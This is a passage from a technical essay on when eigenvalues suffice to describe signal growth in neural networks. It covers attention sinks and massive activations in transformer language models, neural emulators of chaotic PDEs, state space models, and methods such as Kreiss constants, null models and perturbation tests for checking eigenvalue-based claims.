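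Another problem is that averaging the heads counts a sink head as much as any other, as if it copied the first token's content to the whole text. In a real model, how much a head adds also depends on its value and output weights. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the first token unless the previous token is an apostrophe. The first token's value vector was the shortest in the text, so the head added little when it attended there.

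Value and output weights could also counteract mixing in other heads. Súkeník and colleagues prove that these weights, combined with a skip connection, can keep tokens distinct even under equal attention. But they found this to be rare in trained language models, where spreading attention more evenly made tokens more similar in most heads. Leaving out these weights may therefore not reverse the general effect of mixing, but it can greatly misstate its size. Li's calculation also omits the MLP layers.

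### Do sinks limit mixing in a working model?

In Li's calculation, an attention sink erases the differences between tokens by giving them all the first token's value. A sink can preserve those differences in a real transformer, because the head adds little and the skip connection carries each token forward. In both cases, the sink reduces how much a change to one later token affects the others.

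To test whether attention sinks limit mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread. When they removed the special token that normally begins every text, the change affected the other tokens' representations much more, and attention became more even. This supports the idea that sinks limit mixing in the full network, including its value weights and MLPs.

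Removing the starting token also gives the model an input it rarely saw in training, so the test does not isolate the effect of the sink. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with this token always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spreading in Gemma could come from this kind of general breakdown. Their comparison of training lengths avoids this problem. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many, as expected if sinks protect against the greater mixing in long texts.

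### Clamping three coordinates

Li also looked for the cause of the sinks. At the first token, a few coordinates of the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers call these massive activations. Li held the three largest coordinates at zero or at their typical value throughout the network.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token, before | 0.547 | 0.640 | 0.675 |
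| After clamping | 0.550 | 0.713 | 0.049 |
| Kreiss constant of the remainder, before | 1.94 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| After clamping | 2.40 | 1.14 | 7.44 |

In Llama, clamping the three massive coordinates almost eliminated the attention sink on the first token and raised the Kreiss constant fivefold. Attention to the previous token and to the token itself barely changed, and clamping three random coordinates had no noticeable effect. The three massive coordinates therefore cause Llama's heads to attend to the first token. The rise in the Kreiss constant is weaker evidence, because reducing attention to the first token makes the remainder larger anyway.

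Clamping also raised Llama's loss from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than the 11.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The experiment shows what the sink depends on, but not whether losing the sink harmed the predictions, because many other parts of the network may depend on the same coordinates. It also used only eight texts.

Li concludes that GPT-2 and Pythia produce their sinks in some other way, but a more selective experiment shows that GPT-2's sink depends partly on the three massive coordinates. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) removed only the key weights that read these coordinates. Attention to the first position fell to 65% of its usual level, while removing the weights for three random coordinates changed nothing. Li's clamping also changed the input to every normalisation step, which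 might have let other coordinates compensate.

Attention sinks can form without massive activations. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a learned gate on the value vectors removes the massive activations but leaves the sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that changes to a model's design can control the two separately.

Li also considered whether massive activations might be a case of transient amplification by attention. The timing is evidence against this, because the activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

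### Predicting what heads do

To decide the study's main question, Li used two groups of measures to predict properties of heads held out of the regression. The first group contained eigenvalues and simpler measures, such as operator norms and attention to the first token. The second contained Kreiss constants, pseudospectra and other measures of non-normality. The table shows where the second group either predicted better than the first or improved the prediction when added to it. An improvement counted only if it held under two ways of scaling the data.

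| Property to predict | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long differences between tokens persist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the transient | Yes | No | Yes |
| Growth after the first step | No | Yes | No |
| Whether it is a previous-token head | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether it is an induction head | No | No | No |
| How much the model depends on it | No | No | No |

The non-normal measures did best at predicting persistence. In Llama, they explained about 45% of the variation, compared with 31% to 42% for the other group. But persistence, transient size and growth are properties of the attention patterns, so the pseudospectrum should help to predict them. One can also calculate them directly from the patterns' powers. Li acknowledges this overlap for growth after the first step. In GPT-2, the Kreiss constant predicted that growth well, but the other non-normal measures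 explained almost none of its variation.

Identifying previous-token heads is a better test of whether these measures reveal what a head does, and the measures helped with this in two of the three models. They weren't needed for induction heads, where the simpler group of measures already explained about 60% of the variation in how strongly heads perform induction.

Neither group of measures predicted which heads matter most to the model's output. When Li removed heads and measured the damage, both groups explained almost none of the variation, and they ranked the five most important heads worse than chance. Measures of the QK weights had also failed to predict which heads depend on their directed part. Li suggests that a head's importance comes from its connections to the rest of the network. For example, a head that copies the previous token matters much more if a later induction head uses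 its output, but the first head's attention pattern doesn't show whether this happens.

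## When is an eigenvalue reading good enough, and how can one check?

Eigenvalues are more reliable evidence of growth than of decay. An eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value proves that some disturbance grows in one step, whether or not the matrix is normal. But if the matrix is non-normal, a disturbance can grow in one step even when every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

### A successful prediction

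In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used eigenvalues to predict which neural emulators would fail. An emulator is a network that replaces a physics simulation by predicting a system's next state from its current one, then using that prediction as its next input. These emulators learned the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic system, mostly in steps of 0.001 time units.

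Of the 29 emulators, two predicted the next state directly and 27 predicted a rate of change, which a numerical integrator used to update the state. The simplest integrator turns the state u into u + Δt·N(u), where N is the network and Δt is the time step. For each emulator, Ainslie and colleagues computed the Jacobian at the starting state and converted its largest eigenvalue λ into a growth rate per unit of time, log|λ|/Δt.

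The two direct emulators had growth rates of 48 and 60, while no emulator with an integrator exceeded 0.34. Small disturbances in the real system grow at a rate on the order of 0.1. As expected from their eigenvalues, the direct emulators failed within tens or hundreds of steps. The emulators with an integrator had errors orders of magnitude smaller over the same period, although several drifted away in much longer runs.

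Converting eigenvalues to growth rates matters because similar eigenvalues can correspond to very different rates. One emulator with an integrator used steps of 0.1 and had a largest eigenvalue of 1.019, close to the direct emulators' 1.049 and 1.062. But its growth rate was only 0.19, and it remained stable, whereas the direct emulators' growth rates were hundreds of times too high. An eigenvalue above 1 is not itself a fault. Bangera and Gupta (2026) point out in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* that an accurate emulator of a chaotic system should have one, because nearby states of the real system also move apart.

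### Does an integrator make eigenvalues sufficient?

Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvalues can miss transient amplification, but argue that an integrator nearly removes the problem. Its Jacobian, like a residual layer's, has the form I + Δt·M, so a small Δt makes each step almost normal.

But small departures from normality can add up over many steps. Suppose M has rows (−0.1, 5) and (0, −0.2). With Δt = 0.001, each step has a Henrici departure of only 0.0035, and both eigenvalues indicate decay. Yet an input can grow to 12.5 times its original size after about 6,900 steps. The emulators ran for up to 100,000 steps, well beyond that point.

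The argument also assumes that the norm of M is moderate. Ainslie and colleagues estimate that norm from the spread of the eigenvalues, but a non-normal matrix can have a norm much larger than its eigenvalues. They would need singular values to check the assumption.

Their results over many steps don't settle the question either. They predict the error after k steps as

(error made in one step) × (aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1),

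where a is the size of the largest eigenvalue. This formula matched the measured errors well after ten steps. But for a = 1.0002 the second factor is 10.009, and with no amplification it would be 10. The match therefore shows that one-step errors add up, and it reveals almost nothing about amplification, as Ainslie and colleagues note.

The derivation covers runs much shorter than 1,000 steps. At about 1,000 steps, the emulators departed from the predicted line, both above and below it. By 10,000 steps, an emulator based on an ordinary fully connected network had an error about as large as the difference between two unrelated states. Another, based on a Fourier neural operator, which processes the state partly as a sum of waves, had a smaller error, although its largest eigenvalue was slightly higher (1.000201 compared with 1.000175).

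The formula ranks the two emulators correctly if we extend it to 10,000 steps and take a tenth of the ten-step error as the one-step error. It predicts an error of about 3.5 for the first emulator and 0.37 for the second, on a scale where unrelated states differ by about 1. But adding up the one-step errors predicts 1.3 and 0.11, which gives the same ranking without using eigenvalues.

### Equal eigenvalues, different errors

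Ainslie and colleagues report one clear exception to their eigenvalue ranking. Two emulators had the same architecture and integrator, and their largest eigenvalues were 1.00019 and 1.00020. After ten steps, the first emulator's error was about five times the second's. The second was trained with an extra penalty on errors in fine spatial detail, which reduced its error at each step.

They also suggest that the second emulator's errors pointed away from the directions that its Jacobian amplified most. They measured this by the angle between the error and each right eigenvector. But in a non-normal matrix, the left eigenvector determines how strongly an error excites a mode. And if the Jacobians are as close to normal as they argue, the direction of an error could change its growth over ten steps by less than 10%, too little to explain a fivefold difference.

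This pair fits a broader tendency. Among the 24 emulators with ordinary (explicit) integrators, those with larger eigenvalues tended to have smaller errors after ten steps. The published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.4 between the largest eigenvalue and the error, mainly because some architectures and training methods made smaller errors at each step. The eigenvalues separated the two broad classes of emulator but did not correctly rank the emulators within the better class by accuracy.

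Bangera and Gupta measured amplification more directly. They took the errors an emulator made at each step and calculated how large those errors would have become under the true equation. They then divided the emulator's actual error by this figure. A ratio of 1 means the emulator amplifies its errors only as much as the real system would.

All their emulators added the network's output to the current state. They followed the errors for one Lyapunov time, the time in which a small disturbance to the real system grows by a factor of e. This is about 14 time units for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, whereas the derivation by Ainslie and colleagues is valid only for times much shorter than 1 unit. The ratio was close to 1 for many emulators, but 12 for a small convolutional residual network and 33 for a small transformer. Adding the current state back therefore doesn't guarantee realistic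 amplification.

These results don't show that non-normality caused the excess. Bangera and Gupta did not report the eigenvalues, which might also have been too large, and their time steps were between 0.2 and 10, so the argument for near-normality was weaker. The ratio was still useful. Training the emulators further to match the true equation's Jacobian reduced the error by more than 10% in all 20 cases where the ratio was at least 4, but in only 1 of the 34 cases where it was at most 1.25. Bangera and Gupta chose these thresholds after seeing the results.

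### When eigenvalues are enough

Eigenvalue readings are safest when a network's design makes its matrices normal. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* sorts sequence models by whether one fixed change of coordinates makes every update matrix diagonal. Such a change exists for S4D, the LRU and all three versions of Mamba, but generally not for DeltaNet and RWKV-7, because their matrices don't commute.

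A model can pass the test and still be non-normal, because the new coordinates need not be perpendicular. S4, for example, starts from the non-normal HiPPO matrix but passes whenever its matrix has a full set of eigenvectors. Eigenvalues are enough only for models that store their state in the diagonal coordinates, and only for claims about that stored state.

In DeltaNet, the eigenvalues of each step's update matrix correctly rule out growth because the matrix is symmetric, and therefore normal. But they don't describe the combined effect of several steps. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that products of such matrices can equal any matrix with a norm of at most 1, if their eigenvalues can range from −1 to 1. For example, two reflections, each with eigenvalues 1 and −1, can combine into a rotation with complex eigenvalues.

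If a network applies the same matrix repeatedly, eigenvalues also give the correct long-run rate of decay. They don't give how much signal remains, which for the earlier example A, with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8), can be 50 times what remains under a normal matrix with the same eigenvalues. A half-life calculated from the eigenvalues may therefore be correct even when a signal strength calculated from them is wrong. A claim that signals have shrunk below their original size is safe only after a number of steps set by the eigenvector condition number, about 44 steps for A.

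Waiting doesn't help if new inputs keep arriving, because each one starts its own transient. If A receives the input (0, 1) at every step, its state approaches (250, 5). With the matching normal matrix, no constant input of the same size can push the state beyond a length of 10. Kostić and colleagues measure this cumulative effect by adding the norms of all the powers of a matrix, starting with the identity. The sum is 1/(1 − ρ) for a normal matrix, which is 10 here, and more than 250 for A. Emulators are subject to this cumulative effect because they make a new error at every step.

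Eigenvalues are also sufficient for claims about quantities that depend only on them, such as the trace (their sum) and the determinant (their product). The determinant is especially useful for deep networks because the determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. In the earlier stack that alternated between B, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and its transpose, the eigenvalues correctly show that every two layers reduce areas to a sixteenth, even though those layers stretch one direction by a factor of 4.49.

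An invariant of the matrix, such as its trace, supports claims only about that invariant. Ainslie and colleagues suggest estimating the largest eigenvalue of an emulator with an integrator by dividing the trace by the number of dimensions, which gives the average eigenvalue. The eigenvalues differ in the third decimal place, but the growth to be detected is only about 0.0002 per step, so the average could easily be below 1 when the largest eigenvalue is above it.

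### A claim to check

Dräger's 72-unit sequence-replay network is a good test case because its eigenvalues suggest a simple explanation. It replays sequences of 64 values, and exactly 64 of its eigenvalues have a magnitude of at least 90% of the spectral radius. Dräger found the same number with cut-offs of 85% and 95%, so these eigenvalues are clearly separate from the rest.

A linear network that could replay any such sequence forever would need at least 64 eigenvalues on the unit circle. One possible reading is therefore that the 64 leading modes store the 64 values and rotate them into place for the output. The following steps test this reading and also apply to other networks.

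To check an eigenvalue reading, one needs to state the claim and its horizon, the number of steps over which it should hold. The weaker claim here is that the leading modes can retain 64 values for the 128 steps of the test. The stronger claim is that the eigenvalues explain why the network gives the right output. Knowing the horizon is enough to refute some claims. In a linear network, for example, a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps only 28% of its size after 128 steps, so it could not hold a value at nearly full strength.

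The ordinary length of the state is a reasonable norm for a tanh network such as this one, but other systems need a different norm. For a weather model, *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (Winkler and Denhard, 2025) used a measure of energy that combines wind and temperature. If amplification disappears under another norm that is equally reasonable for the inputs and outputs, the network does not amplify signals in any sense that matters for its task.

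One can check an eigenvalue reading by measuring growth over the whole horizon. For Dräger's network, this means computing the Henrici departure of the recurrent matrix and the norms of its powers up to the 128th. Because the tanh slopes change with the state, one should also multiply the Jacobians along several actual replays and compute the norms of those products.

If the norms never exceed the corresponding products of spectral radii, no signal grows more than the eigenvalues indicate, however high the Henrici departure is. If any norm is larger, some signals can grow more than that. The eigenvalues could still describe the growth of signals that occur in the task, because the network may never receive an input that it strongly amplifies.

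### Choosing a comparison

**Compare the result with null models.** The choice of null model determines what a difference means.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal matrix | Eigenvalues | Eigenvalues alone do not determine the growth |
| Gaussian random matrix | Overall size | The growth is unusual for a matrix of that size |
| Shuffled matrix | Entry values and any mask | The arrangement of the weights matters |
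| Matrix with random input and output directions | Singular values | The relation between those directions matters |
| Untrained network | Architecture and starting weights | Training changed the growth |

Amplification can occur without training, so it is necessary to compare a trained network with random matrices. *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (2012) finds hidden feedforward links that amplify activity even when excitatory and inhibitory connections are random. If a trained network amplifies no more than suitable random matrices do, its amplification is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

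The normal matrix shows what the eigenvalues alone would predict. Training is very unlikely to produce an exactly normal matrix, so we can infer little about learning from how the trained matrix differs from it. For a network with many layers, one should construct a comparison matrix for each layer and multiply these matrices, because comparing single layers would miss how they combine.

Dräger's network started from an orthogonal matrix, which is normal, so its entire feedforward part appeared during training. This doesn't show that the feedforward part is useful or that it forms a chain. Orhan and Pitkow make the same point about the Henrici index.

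When the correct behaviour is known, it can provide a better comparison than any random matrix. Bangera and Gupta's ratio uses the true equation's Jacobian for this comparison. A strongly non-normal emulator may be accurate if the physical system is just as non-normal.

### Testing the network itself

The calculations so far describe a linear approximation, so the next step is to test the real network. One adds a small disturbance in the predicted direction, which is the first right singular vector of the product of Jacobians, lets the network run, and compares the result with the effects of disturbances of equal size in random directions.

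Without computing any derivatives, Winkler and Denhard estimated the fastest-growing disturbances in Pangu-Weather, a Huawei network that forecasts the weather 24 hours at a time. They started with random noise, ran the network on disturbed and undisturbed weather, and used the differences between the forecasts to construct new disturbances. They repeated this until they had explored 96 directions.

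On average over three months of daily forecasts, the disturbances they found grew from the first day. Random disturbances shrank sharply on the first day and took about four days to regain their original size. Testing with random noise alone would have made the network seem to suppress small errors quickly.

If the predicted disturbance does not grow in the real network, the linear prediction is wrong for disturbances of that size. Winkler and Denhard warn that the disturbance may be too large, so one should repeat the test with smaller ones. In Dräger's network, one would apply the disturbance just after the last symbol and count the errors in the replay. If the disturbance grew but caused no more errors than random ones, its growth would have no special effect on the task at that size.

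**Removing the feedforward part** tests the stronger claim that the eigenvalues fully explain the network's output. If they did, the output would not change. In Dräger's network, correct signs dropped from 100% to 62%, which refutes the claim. Random changes of the same size are again a useful control.

The weaker claim may still be true. Dräger did not refit the output weights after the deletion, and notes that doing so would answer a different question. If refitting them restored the replay, the 64 values would still be in the network's state, and the eigenvalues would have correctly indicated how long the memory lasts. The feedforward part would determine how the state represents the values. If refitting did not help, the feedforward part would be needed to get the values into the lasting modes or keep them there.

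The deletions can also show whether an analysis of only the largest eigenvalues leaves out something important. Dräger trained other networks to add up whichever of several inputs a cue indicated. An analysis of the leading modes alone would have missed most of what these networks depended on. Deleting the links among the modes outside the leading group raised the error by 0.94, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. Deleting the links from those modes to the leading group raised it by 0.37.

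The same deletions changed nothing in the replay network that Dräger constrained to be normal, because it had almost no feedforward part to delete. It had 68 leading eigenvalues, close to the unconstrained network's 64, so counting leading eigenvalues would not have shown which network depended on its feedforward part.
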